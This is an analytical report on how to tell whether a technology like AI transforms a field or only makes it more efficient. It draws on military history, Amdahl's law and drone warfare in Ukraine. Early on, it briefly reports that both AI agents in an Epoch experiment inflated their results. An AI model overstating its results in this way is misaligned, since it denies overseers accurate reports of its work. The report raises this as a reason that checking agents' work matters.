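Biddle's theory of land warfare implies that if AI gave every army competent planning, weak armies would gain most, and quick victories might become rarer. The effect would be partial, because soldiers would still have to dig in, stay hidden and trust their leaders.

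The hardest reply to answer is that organisations must also give AI the authority to act. Even at Anthropic, which has strong reasons to let its agents work freely, people are a constraint. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports that agents waiting for human input cause 80 percent of the delays in Claude sessions, and that the median employee spends 20 percent more time in meetings than a year ago. The 80 percent is a share of the delays, not of all working time, so it does not show how much faster the work would go without people.

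Competition will push organisations to hand over more work to AI agents, which suggests that this is another delay. But that will only happen if the agents are trustworthy. Both agents in Epoch's experiment inflated their results, and agents that do this must be checked, which takes skill. If people can neither check AI's work easily nor rely on other AI systems to check it, the skill of checking will be scarce and premise 5 will fail. The reply would then defeat the conclusion for as long as that remained true.

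### What would favour this view over slow diffusion

Better models alone would not settle the dispute, because Narayanan and Kapoor also expect methods to improve quickly while adaptation lags. The two views differ on whether users still need their own skill. If slow diffusion is right, organisations with the same AI system should get very different results for many years, as American and German factories did with electric motors. If AI supplies the skill, weaker organisations should catch up quickly.

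*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that nearly everyone at OpenAI uses its coding agent, while adoption outside the company is lower and more uneven, although active users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. The wide gap so far fits slow diffusion better, but the study measures use rather than results, and six months is a short time for a gap to close.

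In AI research, the best evidence for this view would be agents that repeatedly passed tests like those of Kirgis and colleagues, on questions from many unpublished papers, without a person having to rescue the project. A rise in the number of tasks they can do is weaker evidence if people still do the planning and make the judgements. Epoch AI has rated how far current systems automate each of more than sixty AI research tasks, on a scale from 0 to 5, so an observer could track the lowest ratings instead of the average.

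Outside AI research, the equivalent would be an ordinary manufacturer with no AI specialists that let an AI system redesign its work and, within two or three years, overtook competitors that had spent a decade reorganising. One such company could be lucky, but ten in different industries would be very hard to explain if AI were spreading the way electricity did.

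## Six tests for telling transformation from efficiency

People who disagree about a new technology are often looking at different evidence. Krepinevich looks for a leap in military effectiveness, Biddle looks at how armies fight, and economists look at whether firms have rebuilt their work. Each kind of evidence can be used to test whether a technology is transforming a field or making its existing methods more efficient. This report assembled the set of six tests below from these writers' arguments, and another reader might have ended up with a different number.

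- *Results test*: have outcomes, and not only tools, departed from the earlier trend?
- *Use test*: do outcomes follow who has the technology, or how well people use it?
- *Adaptation test*: does the gain survive once opponents or competitors respond?
- *Old-methods test*: are those who keep the old methods merely slower, or unable to compete?
- *Reorganisation test*: have people rebuilt institutions and working methods around the technology?
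- *Bottleneck test*: does the technology relax the constraint that set the pace of the field?

### Results and use

The results test is closest to Krepinevich's position, since he required a dramatic gain in effectiveness. It requires a record of outcomes long enough to show a trend and then a break in it. Outcomes might be ground taken or soldiers lost for an army, or how many patients survive for a hospital. The number of drones an army has bought and the share of a hospital's staff who use AI are not outcomes.

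The answer can depend entirely on which outcome is measured. In 1940 nobody had made an explosive twice as powerful as the same weight of TNT, and by 1945 the best was 4,500 times as powerful, according to *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (Grace, 2015). AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts the first bombs about 7,000 years ahead of the earlier trend in power for a given weight, but finds no clear progress in cost. An early bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, in 2014 dollars, compared with about $10,500 for TNT itself. The comparison is rough, because the first figure comes from an officer's remark before take-off and the second from a 1920 price for the explosive alone.

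Conventional bombing could also do damage on a similar scale. The U.S. Strategic Bombing Survey (1946) attributes about 185,000 of Japan's 806,000 civilian casualties from air attack to the raid on Tokyo of 9 March 1945, in which hundreds of bombers dropped incendiaries. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, an online post, estimates that atom bombs killed people at about the same cost as firebombing during the war and at about a tenth of the cost by 1950. Destruction per dollar was a sensible thing to measure in late 1945, but it would have shown no clear break, even though destruction per aircraft had risen so much that a single aircraft could destroy a city.

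Biddle's use test compares people who have the same technology but use it differently, as the French and German armies did with tanks in 1940. If their results differ widely, ownership of the technology is a poor predictor of who will benefit. The test cannot by itself separate a transformation from an efficiency gain, because some transformations depend heavily on skill and others depend mostly on possession.

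Clean comparisons are also rare. In *Past Revolutions, Future Transformations*, a RAND study, Hundley (1999) contrasts two battles in the Zulu War of 1879. At Isandlwana the Zulus wiped out a British force that had no machine guns, and at Ulundi they lost to a British force with four Gatling guns. Hundley describes the two British forces as similar in size, but the one at Ulundi was more than twice as large and fought in a closed square, while the troops at Isandlwana had spread out in a thin line. His example from the Franco-Prussian War is better evidence. In 1870 the French put their machine guns among the artillery, where longer-range Prussian guns destroyed them before they could fire. The British later used machine guns to support infantry directly, with devastating effect.

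### Adaptation and old methods

The adaptation test comes mostly from Colin Gray, who expected opponents to adjust to whatever worked. Results from a technology's first campaign are therefore weaker evidence than results from later campaigns, when the other side has had time to respond.

This test can make a real transformation look like a failure. By 1918 attackers could break through machine-gun defenses, but they did it using the modern system, and nobody went back to advancing in dense formations. The observer should check both whether the first user kept a lead and whether the old way of fighting came back.

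The old-methods test comes from Hundley, who defines an RMA as a change that makes a core ability of a dominant force obsolete, creates a new ability in a new dimension of warfare, or both. Between the world wars, for example, American battleships could fire accurately at about 20 miles. Aircraft carriers fought each other at 100 to 200 miles, so better gunnery could not have saved the battleship's position.

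The strongest evidence of transformation is that capable, well-funded users of the old methods start losing to newcomers. If only badly run organisations lose, bad management may explain it. This test misses cases where there was no old method to replace, which is why Hundley's definition has a second half. The intercontinental missile, for example, gave countries an ability they had not had before. The same is true of much new science.

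The evidence for this test often arrives late. Hundley finds that people frequently doubt a new way of fighting until it succeeds in battle. He suggests watching which ideas dominant forces attack most vehemently, which could give earlier warning. But established experts also attack bad ideas, and Hundley thinks there have probably been as many failed revolutions in military affairs as successful ones.

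### Reorganisation

The reorganisation test is whether organisations have changed their structure to use the technology. Krepinevich made organisational change one of his four necessary elements of a military revolution, and economists found that factories gained most from electricity after owners had rebuilt them around it. The best evidence is that people have given something up, such as a type of unit, a building, a training course or a career path. A new office for the technology is weak evidence because it is easy to set up.

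The changes that matter can be small. The British launched the first carrier air raid on Christmas Day 1914, and they ended the First World War with nearly a dozen carriers when no other navy had one. Yet in 1939 their main carriers held 24 to 30 aircraft, compared with 80 to 100 on American ones. British ships were somewhat smaller, but Hundley attributes most of the difference to the British practice of storing, refuelling and rearming all aircraft below deck. The Americans parked many of theirs on the flight deck, so they could launch larger attacks. Fleet lists and organisation charts would not have shown this difference in practice.

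Reorganisation can also be a mistake, like the divisions that the US Army designed for nuclear battles. And people can disagree about whether a navy has reorganised. CSET credits American ideas and organisation with a decisive advantage over Japan, which had equally advanced carriers, but Hundley counts Japan's navy among those that developed carrier warfare. American shipyards also built far more carriers during the war, which makes it hard to tell how much the ideas contributed.

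### The bottleneck test and the speed-up formula

The bottleneck test involves finding out which steps of a project took longest before a technology arrived, then checking whether the technology shortens them. It comes from the debate over how much AI can speed up whole projects, in which Narayanan has pointed out that programmers spend most of their time on things other than writing code.

The arithmetic is known as Amdahl's law. Amdahl (1967), in *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities*, argued that adding processors to a computer has limited value because some steps in a program must run one after another. Suppose a job takes one unit of time, and a new tool makes a share p of it faster by a factor s. The rest of the job still takes 1 − p, and the accelerated part now takes p/s. The speed-up of the whole job is the old time divided by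 the new time:

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If a tool does 40 percent of a job 100 times faster, the new time is 0.6 + 0.004 = 0.604 of the old time, so the whole job goes about 1.66 times faster. If it does 95 percent of the job 100 times faster, the new time is 0.05 + 0.0095 = 0.0595, and the job goes about 17 times faster. An infinitely fast tool would raise the first speedup only to 1.67 and the second to 20. A tool that was only 10 times faster but covered 60 percent of the job would make the whole job about 2.2 times faster, which is more than any tool limited to 40 percent could achieve. The calculation for AI research in the previous section is the special case in which the tool takes no time.

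Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies the formula to whole fields. He suggests that AI could address perhaps 90 percent of what slows down pure mathematics, which would allow up to a tenfold speed-up. For commercial aviation he suggests 30 percent, which would allow up to about 1.4 times, because companies still have to build prototypes, satisfy regulators and replace fleets. These shares are illustrative guesses. Measured shares would be much better evidence, but few fields have them.

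Amdahl's formula assumes that people keep doing the same job, and it misleads most when they don't. Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, describes three engineering programs that his group ran on 1,024 processors. Between 0.4 and 0.8 percent of the work had to run in sequence, so the formula allows a speed-up of roughly 110 to 200 times. The group achieved 1,016 to 1,021 because it made the problems larger to suit the machine and compared the time taken with what one processor would have needed for the larger problem. The group could get a far more detailed answer in the same time, but not the original answer a thousand times sooner. The formula therefore measures efficiency gains well, but it can miss a transformation in which people use the faster tool to attempt something else.

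How much the extra work helps depends on the field. A biologist who analyses data 100 times faster does not learn 100 times as much from the same experiment. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, builds a model of research in which one parameter sets how far doing more of one task can make up for a shortage of another. Amdahl's law corresponds to one value of that parameter, and an earlier study he co-wrote, covering hundreds of scientific and technical fields, put the typical field near that value. As an informal check, he notes that his computer takes a minute to run a regression that would take him a lifetime by hand, but that economics has not advanced at anything like that rate.

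Suppose machines account for a third of research spending and become infinitely productive. The plain formula gives a speed-up of 1.5. Jones gets 2.25, because researchers can also move the money they used to spend on machines to the slow human tasks, which makes those tasks 1.5 times faster. The extra gain is possible only where money speeds up the slow tasks. Money could pay for more laboratory staff, for example, but it could not shorten a five-year follow-up of patients.

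Jones counts a tenfold increase in the rate of progress as transformative. Under the same starting assumptions, AI would have to take over about half of the tasks human researchers now do before such an increase was possible, however well it did them.

### Four past cases

The table applies the tests to three weapons and to the shipping container.

| Test | Machine gun | Aircraft carrier | Atom bomb | Shipping container |
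|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results | Clear break in Europe from 1914 | Clear break from 1942 | Break per kilogram, not per dollar | Clear break by the late 1960s |
| Use | Depended on use | Depended on use | Depended mostly on possession | Depended on use |
| Adaptation | Attackers recovered by 1918, using new methods | Gain lasted through the war | American monopoly ended in 1949, but the danger remained | Rivals copied it, and costs stayed low |
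| Old methods | Could not compete | Could not compete | Still decided most wars | Could not compete on main routes |
| Reorganisation | Yes, by 1918 | Yes | Yes, with false starts | Yes |
| Bottleneck | Relaxed the limit on defenders' firepower | Relaxed the limit on range | Relaxed it for destroying cities, not for holding ground | Seemed to relax only part of it |

The tests conflict most on the atom bomb. The strategist Bernard Brodie wrote in 1946 that the main purpose of the military had been to win wars, and that "from now on its chief purpose must be to avert them." Walt, a longtime believer in the nuclear revolution, notes in *Rethinking the "Nuclear Revolution"* that the United States has fought at least five significant wars since the Second World War. Avey (2023) reviews four recent books which point out that nuclear-armed states went on competing for weapons, allies and territory,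 though the books also accept that major war between such states has become less likely. The bomb transformed what great powers could risk doing to each other, but much of the rest of warfare still relied on the old methods, so a single yes or no answer would be misleading.

The shipping container shows how the bottleneck test can fail. If cargo handling is 35% of a voyage's cost (p = 0.35) and loading becomes 37 times cheaper, as it did on McLean's first trip (s = 37), the formula makes the whole voyage about 1.5 times cheaper. The formula leaves out everything that happened once ports, railways and manufacturers rebuilt around the container, so the change looks like a good efficiency gain.

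The table's judgments depend heavily on hindsight. The machine gun's main technology was complete by the 1870s, but most European armies had not reorganised around it by 1900, and its successes had come against opponents in Africa with far fewer firearms. A careful observer could have judged it a useful weapon for colonial wars, as many British officers did. Many American admirals doubted the carrier until the Battle of Midway in June 1942. Before the war, the best evidence of transformation was how the US Navy was changing its practices at sea.

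All four cases are also famous successes, so they cannot show that the tests reject false alarms. The cash machine is a partial check. It lowered costs, so it passes a loose version of the results test, but bank branches stayed competitive, so the old-methods test correctly distinguishes it from the container.

Writing down in advance what would count as transformation helps protect against hindsight. Hundley did this in 1999, when many people were already calling precision weapons a revolution. He judged that it was too soon to tell. He wrote that one thing that would settle it was for aircraft to reliably stop an armoured force of at least a division, over varied ground and against air defences, without help from the army's own tanks.

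### What does not carry over from war

The adaptation test works differently in war and in markets. In war, opponents try to cancel a gain, and they may succeed so completely that the weapon becomes useless. In markets, rivals mostly copy the gain, so the first company loses its advantage, but its customers keep the lower price or better product. When a shipping line's competitors also bought container ships, the line lost its lead, but the transformation of shipping went further. A return to normal profits is therefore weak evidence about whether an industry has changed.

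In science, the thing being studied usually does not adapt to a discovery. A correct proof stays correct, and a protein does not change its shape once someone has worked it out, though bacteria can evolve resistance to an antibiotic. The more common threat to a gain in science is that the remaining problems are harder than the ones already solved. Jones finds that evidence from economic growth and computer chips points this way, so a burst of AI ability would probably speed up progress more at first than later. The adaptation test for science should be whether the faster pace continues after researchers have solved the easy problems.

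The old-methods test is also weaker outside war. An army that keeps obsolete methods may lose a campaign in weeks, but a company that does the same can survive for years on loyal customers, subsidies or regulation. A mathematician who works without a computer can still publish a valid proof. In science, a better sign is whether people who keep the old methods can still reach important results first.

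Biddle's finding about skill needs the same care. He studied combat, where cover and concealment are extremely valuable because each side is trying to kill the other. A chemist with a better instrument faces no such opponent. The economic history of the electric motor separately supports the broader idea that results depend on use, so that idea does not need to rest on the military evidence.

### Three objections

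Some historians would say that transformation is a matter of degree and that a test for it creates a false boundary. Black, in *The RMA Examined*, contrasts analysts who boldly claim novelty with more cautious ones who stress complexity and avoid clear-cut conclusions. The Williams Foundation (2023) adds that people include so many things in a revolution in military affairs (RMA) that they can pick whichever elements suit them.

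The objection is right that the technology often improves smoothly, but a smooth fall in cost can still reach the point where the old methods no longer compete. The six tests give a profile instead of a single score, so an observer can report that a technology passes three of them. Cherry-picking is a danger, and the best defence is to report all six results.

A second objection is that the answer depends on whether the observer looks at a task, an organisation or a whole field. This is true, as the speed-up formula shows. Suppose AI does one task 100 times faster, and that task takes up 40 percent of the time in a design project. The project goes about 1.7 times faster. If design takes up 30 percent of the time needed to bring a product to market, the whole process goes only about 1.13 times faster. It is therefore correct to call this both a transformation of the task and a small efficiency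 gain for the company. Jones describes a similar effect across the economy, where sectors that advance slowly hold back overall growth.

A field can also change completely even if few of its old organisations change, because new ones replace them. Hundley cites a study of 29 business innovations that made established skills obsolete, and 23 of the innovations came from outside the industry.

The remedy is to name the level before applying the tests. It also helps to name the technology precisely, since Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone note that AI may be a method that produces a cluster of technologies, such as language processing, computer vision and robotics, more than a single technology.

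The most serious objection is that early evidence makes slow transformations look smaller than they are. The US Navy needed almost three decades to develop carrier warfare after it began experimenting with aircraft in 1910, and the machine gun took about forty years to change war in Europe. An observer who applied the results test or the old-methods test halfway through either period would have wrongly concluded that no transformation was under way.

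This problem has no complete solution, but some of the tests don't depend on late evidence. People usually have to reorganise before the largest gains arrive, and an observer can measure how a project spends its time at any point. In a technology's early years, the reorganisation and bottleneck tests should therefore carry more weight, and a failed results test should count only as "not yet".

People can defend a failed idea indefinitely by saying it has not worked yet, so that defence needs a limit. In the 1950s, enthusiasts expected nuclear-powered aircraft with almost unlimited range to revolutionise air warfare. The reactors existed, but the engines were too heavy for the aircraft to take off. Waiting was reasonable only while engineers were making the engines lighter. Anyone who asks for more time should name the obstacle and show progress in removing it.

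## Drones in Ukraine

The largest current dispute about whether a new weapon has transformed warfare concerns drones in Russia's war against Ukraine. Both armies use small, cheap drones in enormous numbers, and by most estimates drones now cause the majority of casualties. Some analysts see a revolution in military affairs (RMA), while others see an old kind of war fought with some new equipment.

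People fly most of the drones used in Ukraine, so the war is evidence about cheap precision weapons and only partly about AI. The most common type is the first-person-view (FPV) drone. A former operator writes in War on the Rocks that the pilot wears goggles showing the view from the drone's camera and steers the drone into the target, where up to 1.5 kilograms of explosive detonate. In *The New Revolution in Military Affairs*, Zagorodnyuk (2026) makes the fullest case that a revolution is under way, but he writes that much of the "intelligence" in drone warfare is still human.

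### Three claims about drones before Ukraine

The debate began with much larger drones, which weigh more than 600 kilograms and stay in the air for many hours. Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022), in *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War*, tested three common claims about them:

- Drones favour the attacker, because they are small enough to slip past air defences or cheap enough to overwhelm them.
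- Drones help weaker forces catch up, because they are cheap and simple to use.
- Drones make close combat unnecessary, because they can destroy any target from a distance.

"Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War," a 2022 paper in International Security, tests three claims: that drones favor the attacker, narrow the gap between strong and weak militaries, and eliminate close combat. It examines western Libya in 2019 and 2020, the Syrian civil war, and the 2020 war between Armenia and Azerbaijan over Nagorno-Karabakh, chosen because many people had cited them as proof of a drone revolution. It finds that none of the three claims held up.

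In Libya, the Turkish-backed government in Tripoli fought the forces of General Khalifa Haftar, whose backers included Russia, Egypt and the United Arab Emirates. The government lost 22 of its 24 drones to enemy fire or crashes between early 2019 and mid-2020. Haftar's Russian-made air defences stopped the government's drone operations. In November 2019 Turkey sent surface-to-air missiles, which shot down Haftar's drones, and equipment that jammed his air defences. The government then resumed drone missions. Early in the campaign, Haftar had the stronger force and also used drones more widely and successfully, which is the opposite of what the second claim predicts.

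Calcara and colleagues adapt Biddle's modern system to the air to explain these results. In their version, each side tries to hide from the other's sensors while finding its targets. They conclude that technology matters much more in the air than on land. A trench gives little protection from above, and a radar has to transmit to detect anything, which reveals its position.

The study is strong evidence against the ambitious claims it tested, but drones may change close combat even if they do not abolish it. Its loss rates are also hard to apply to smaller drones. Losing 22 of 24 aircraft stopped the Libyan government's operations and would be a disaster for an air force with crews on board, but an army that receives thousands of drones a day can plan to lose nearly all of them.

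### Fast advances and stalemates with the same weapons

In November 2022 Biddle applied his theory to the war in Ukraine, arguing that it had already seen both rapid advances and stalemates. He was replying to the many commentators who thought by that summer that drones and precision weapons had made large attacks impossible.

| Operation in 2022 | Result | Defence it met |
|---|---|---|
| Russian invasion, from February | Over 110,000 square kilometres in less than a month | Undermanned in the north, shallow in the south |
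| Ukrainian counteroffensive near Kyiv, March and April | Over 50,000 square kilometres retaken | Russian columns that had outrun their supplies |
| Ukrainian attack in Kharkiv, September | Over 6,000 square kilometres in less than two weeks | Thin lines of lower-quality troops |
| Ukrainian attack in Kherson, first month | Little progress and heavy casualties | Deep positions held by better units |

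Kharkiv and Kherson are the most useful battles to compare, because the same two armies fought both in the same autumn with the same weapons. Russia had too few troops to defend both sectors properly and chose Kherson. This fits Biddle's view that quick breakthroughs depend on a weak defence. The battles show that breakthroughs were still possible with the technology of 2022, but not whether they are possible with that of 2026.

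In Military Times in August 2023, Biddle compared tank losses in Ukraine with those of the two world wars. Russia and Ukraine had each lost more than half of their original tanks in a year and a half, which many people took as a sign that the tank was obsolete. Germany lost 113 percent of its starting stock in 1943 and 122 percent in 1944, which was possible because its factories kept building new tanks. The Soviet Union lost 109 percent and 80 percent in the same years. Britain lost over a third of its armour on the continent in three days at Goodwood, and 98 percent of the tanks it started with in four days at Amiens in 1918.

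The Amiens figure is the weakest of these. Critics have objected that most of the British tanks lost there broke down, and a breakdown is not evidence of how effective enemy weapons were. The comparison with the Second World War does not depend on the Amiens figure.

A more serious problem is that losses also fall when an army stops risking its tanks. Ukrainian reconnaissance detected 470 Russian tanks on the southern part of the front alone in May 2023. Between 1 and 24 August 2025 it detected 23 within 70 kilometres of the front line, according to Watling's *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine* (2025), a paper for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. Russia has used more armour since then, though mainly in planned attacks. A low loss rate that August would have shown little about how well Russian tanks survived, because Russia rarely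 exposed them.

Biddle made a similar argument about artillery. He estimated that Ukrainian guns had inflicted about eight Russian casualties per hundred rounds, compared with about three in the Second World War and two in the First. He described this as a steady increase of about 0.05 casualties per hundred rounds each year. The estimate relies on Ukraine's own count of Russian casualties and on the assumption that artillery caused 85 percent of them, which may have been reasonable in 2023 but no longer is.

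### The case for a revolution

Zagorodnyuk was Ukraine's defence minister in 2019 and 2020 and has a stake in how other countries see its innovations, but his argument is careful. He defines a revolution in military affairs much as Krepinevich did, and he accepts that tanks, artillery and infantry remain necessary, because earlier revolutions did not make every older weapon redundant either.

He starts with cost. From the 1990s, Western armies replaced large numbers of inaccurate weapons with small numbers of accurate, expensive ones. Ukraine can now have weapons that are both accurate and numerous, and it reportedly made and deployed four million drones in 2025. Cheap drones also strain defences. When nineteen Russian drones entered Polish airspace in September 2025, intercepting them cost far more than the drones themselves.

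Zagorodnyuk also argues that an air force can now dominate high altitudes while hundreds of small drones still operate a few hundred metres above the ground. Western armies plan to move freely once their aircraft control the sky, and he thinks they can no longer count on that. Drones spot troops as they gather, and attackers usually suffer losses before they reach the enemy. He concludes that armies that keep the old doctrine become "decisively noncompetitive", which almost exactly matches the old-methods test.

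In *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, Davis (2025) uses two models of combat to explain why gathering troops has become so dangerous. Frederick Lanchester developed the first model during World War I. If every soldier can aim at any enemy, a force's strength grows with the square of its numbers but only in proportion to the quality of its weapons. Doubling the number of soldiers makes a force four times as strong, while doubling the effectiveness of each weapon makes it twice as strong, so commanders should concentrate their troops.

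The second model comes from the American naval officer Wayne Hughes, who studied missiles. Missiles arrive in salvos, and the target can shoot some of them down. In simplified form:

targets lost = (weapons that arrive − weapons shot down) / hits needed per target

Suppose a column of ten vehicles can shoot down 20 drones at once, and each vehicle takes three hits to destroy. An attack by 20 drones destroys nothing, an attack by 35 destroys five vehicles, and an attack by 50 destroys all ten. Doubling the column to twenty vehicles lets it shoot down 40 drones. But a longer column is easier to see and attracts drones from a wider area, and if 100 arrive, it loses all twenty vehicles.

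Davis concludes that troops have to stay spread out within drone range, gather briefly to take an objective and then spread out again. Biddle could accept most of this, since dispersal has been part of the modern system since 1918. They disagree about whether drones have only made an old rule apply at greater depth or have changed how armies must fight.

### What has changed since 2023

After its 2023 offensive failed and American aid became unreliable, Ukraine greatly expanded its drone production and pilot training over the following year. Watling describes the result as a belt about 30 kilometres deep in which Ukrainian forces can systematically attack Russian troops and vehicles.

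Other estimates of the depth differ. Myre's (2026) *Drones buzz overhead, troops hunker underground in Ukraine's hellish kill zone* describes a band 10 to 20 miles (16 to 32 kilometres) wide on both sides of the front. CEPA's *Suicide Squads and the Fight for Ukraine* gives 10 to 15 kilometres for one sector. The danger is also uneven, with most FPV kills happening within three kilometres of Ukraine's forward positions, partly because Russian attacks on drone pilots have forced them to work further back.

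In 2023 some people credited artillery with 80 to 90 percent of Ukrainian casualties. Drones have since become the main killer, though their exact share is uncertain. The former operator in War on the Rocks thinks 60 to 70 percent of all casualties is probably about right. *From drone wall to robot shield* (Kirichenko, 2025) cites estimates of up to 80 percent of Russian losses. Zagorodnyuk puts the share at over 80 percent, and a Ukrainian defence source told Burke it was 97.8 percent (*August in Ukraine*, 2026).

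Most of these numbers come from the Ukrainian side and are probably too high. Drones film their own strikes, so their victims are easier to confirm than those of shells or mines. Ukrainian analysts also told Watling that drones had destroyed only about half as many Russian guns as public claims suggest, because Russian crews had recovered and repaired many of the damaged ones. Drones probably do cause most casualties, but the precise share is uncertain.

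Zagorodnyuk also writes that drone units make up 20 percent of Ukraine's personnel, but he gives no source, and the figure lacks the independent support that his casualty figure has. If both figures were right, each member of a drone unit would inflict, on average, 16 times as many casualties as each soldier elsewhere in the force (80/20 divided by 20/80). That ratio would still understate the infantry's contribution. According to Reuters' *Inside Ukraine’s Kill Zone*, foot soldiers often act as lookouts who call in drones instead of firing themselves. Without them, Russian soldiers would have less reason to expose themselves, and the drones would have fewer targets.

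The number of soldiers in any one place has fallen sharply. Reuters describes teams of two or three hiding in small dugouts scattered over many kilometres. Russian attackers usually move in groups of two to five, often under sheeting that hides their body heat from thermal cameras. Others ride motorbikes across open fields. Artillery has dispersed too. Ukrainian crews now dig in and fire one gun at a time, and they rarely fire more than ten rounds before a drone finds them.

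### Why a weapon that usually misses can still matter

RUSI's *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War* (2025) found that 60 to 80 percent of FPV drones missed their targets in 2024. Still, if each drone has a 70 percent chance of missing and the misses are independent, five drones sent at the same target have an 83 percent chance of at least one hit (1 − 0.7⁵). Assuming independence is optimistic, since jamming or fog can stop all five.

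Cost matters more than accuracy for drones in Ukraine. Davis calculates that an army could build more than 130 FPV drones for the price of one Javelin, an American anti-tank missile. He writes that even if only one in ten succeeded, the drones would have 13 times the effect of the missile.

This overstates the advantage against tanks. Watling reports that a suitably modified armoured vehicle can survive 10 to 15 FPV hits with damage that crews can repair, so Davis's 13 hits might not destroy one. At RUSI's hit rates of 20 to 40 percent, 130 drones would score 26 to 52 hits, enough for roughly two to five such tanks. If one Javelin destroys one tank, the drones are still better value, but the gain is much smaller than thirteenfold. One hit is usually enough against a soldier on foot or an unarmoured truck, so the gain there is far larger.

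Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses* reports that when Ukraine sends 100 to 150 long-range drones against a well-defended site, about 10 typically get through. The drones cost $20,000 to $80,000 each, so Ukraine pays between $200,000 and $1.2 million for each one that arrives. Ukraine gets better value from attacking undefended sites, and Russia has too many sites to defend them all.

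### How quickly ground changes hands

Russia took more than 110,000 square kilometres in the first weeks of the war, but its forces have advanced very slowly since then. They needed 18 months just to infiltrate Pokrovsk, a small city in the Donetsk region, according to NPR's *Ukraine's last eastern strongholds hang on as Russia fights to take Donbas* (2025). In August 2026 small groups of Russian infantry were inside Kostyantynivka, another city in the region, but the main force had not yet entered most of it, a Ukrainian observer reported in the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, August 26, 2026* (2026).

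The front still moves. The Conflict Intelligence Team's *Sitrep for August 24-27, 2026* (2026) describes a local Russian breakthrough near Dobropillia. The journalist David Axe reports that Russian gains rose that month in key sectors, and he expects them to slow in winter, when the trees lose the leaves that hide infantry from drones. But no advance since 2022 has come close to the speed of the Kharkiv offensive, and in Myre's account the line has barely moved in four years.

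Drones did not start the stalemate in Ukraine. The front had largely stopped moving, and Ukraine's 2023 offensive had failed, before Ukraine expanded its drone force in 2024. Deep defences, mines and artillery were enough to stop large attacks, as Biddle's theory predicts. Drones may well be keeping the front where it is, and they have clearly changed how soldiers live and die there.

### How drones do on the six tests

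| Test | Evidence from Ukraine | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Results | Drones replaced artillery as the main killer, but the front had already slowed | Pass for casualties, not for territory |
| Use | Hit rates and losses vary widely with skill | Outcomes depend on use |
| Adaptation | Ukraine's lead shrank, but massed attacks have not returned | Pass so far |
| Old methods | Massed attacks fail, while tanks, guns and infantry remain necessary | Depends on conditions in Ukraine |
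| Reorganisation | Both armies have created specialised drone forces | Pass |
| Bottleneck | Hitting small targets became much easier, but taking ground did not | Fail for taking ground |

The use test gives the clearest support to Biddle. Watling reports that a few of the best Ukrainian units now begin an attack by spending several days finding the enemy's guns, drone pilots and supply routes. They then cut off one sector by dropping mines from drones and destroy its defences piece by piece. Finally, they pin down the survivors with drones and heavy weapons while infantry and armoured vehicles clear the position. Ukrainian officers put losses at about 5 percent in good terrain and 10 percent in bad terrain, against up to 50 percent for failed assaults that do not use these methods. The figures come from only two commanders, who developed the tactics themselves, and they exaggerate the difference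 by comparing successful attacks with failures. Even so, skill very likely makes some difference.

Both sides have partly adapted to drones. They jam the radio links that control them, so Russia has invested heavily in drones controlled through a fibre-optic cable, which can't be jammed. Russian units such as the Rubicon Centre hunt Ukrainian drone operators, according to Forces News, and Russia has also copied Ukraine's drone tactics. These responses have reduced Ukraine's advantage without bringing back the armoured columns of 2022. Armies in the First World War similarly adapted to the machine gun without returning to their earlier tactics.

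The evidence for reorganisation is also strong, because armies have given up older equipment and practices. A Ukrainian brigade typically has only a company of tanks. Remote-controlled ground vehicles carry much of the ammunition and many of the wounded. Brigades run their own workshops and modify drones within weeks, work that armies used to leave to industry.

The case that drones have transformed the war is weakest on the bottleneck test. An attacker has to cross open ground alive and then keep its troops supplied, and drones have made both harder. They have eased a different constraint, as commanders previously could not afford to find and attack every soldier or truck. Ukrainian drone teams now see far more targets than they can hit, because each FPV drone needs a trained pilot with a fast video link. AI could ease that limit by guiding drones without a pilot, but in 2025 Ukrainian operators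 told Watling that target-locking software worked well only against objects with regular outlines, such as antennas and air defence systems. They preferred to steer by hand whenever they had a video feed.

### Is this only about Ukraine?

The old-methods test is the hardest to judge because Ukraine and Russia are fighting under unusual conditions. Neither side controls the air. Ukraine has too few infantry and has often lacked shells. It turned to drones partly because it could make them itself. Senior officers in its drone regiments told Watling that they use FPV drones very inefficiently because they lack alternatives. Russia sends poorly trained infantry forward with little support, which gives drone pilots easy targets.

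Biddle's theory would be in doubt if an enemy could find every hidden soldier and had a weapon to use on each. Drones have largely supplied the weapons, but leaves, fog, darkness and thermal sheeting still hide people well enough for some Russian infiltrators to keep reaching Ukrainian positions. Armies still use Biddle's modern system, though it has become harder to carry out.

Burke cites a report that a battalion of Ukrainian drone operators nearly wiped out an American armoured brigade in an exercise at Hohenfels, Germany. This suggests that a well-equipped army would suffer badly if it had not adapted to drones. The exercise is weak evidence of how the brigade would fare once it had adapted, or with the support of a full air campaign. Burke himself came back from Ukraine convinced that tanks and people are still central.

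The decisive test would be an attack on a prepared drone defence by an army with control of the air at higher altitudes, plenty of shells and well-trained infantry. If that army broke through using massed armour with acceptable losses, much of what has happened in Ukraine would look like the result of shortages. If it had to split into groups of three and advance a few hundred metres at a time, as troops in Ukraine have, Zagorodnyuk would be right about the old doctrine.

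## AI in targeting, command and autonomous weapons

The American air campaign against Iran in 2026 is better evidence than the war in Ukraine about whether AI is transforming warfare, because US forces used AI on a large scale to help choose what to bomb. But it is evidence only about present systems, which sort information and make proposals for people to approve. Most predictions of an AI revolution in warfare concern future systems that could also plan and fight, and their effects may be different.

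### What military AI does now

Most military AI sorts data. Computer vision software, which recognises objects in images, goes through drone video and satellite pictures much faster than analysts can. The best-known system is the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir developed out of a Pentagon project. According to Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*, it takes in video, radar and radio signals from over 150 kinds of sensor, marks people and vehicles on a map, and labels them as friendly, enemy or civilian. It can then propose up to 1,000 targets an hour and recommend a weapon for each.

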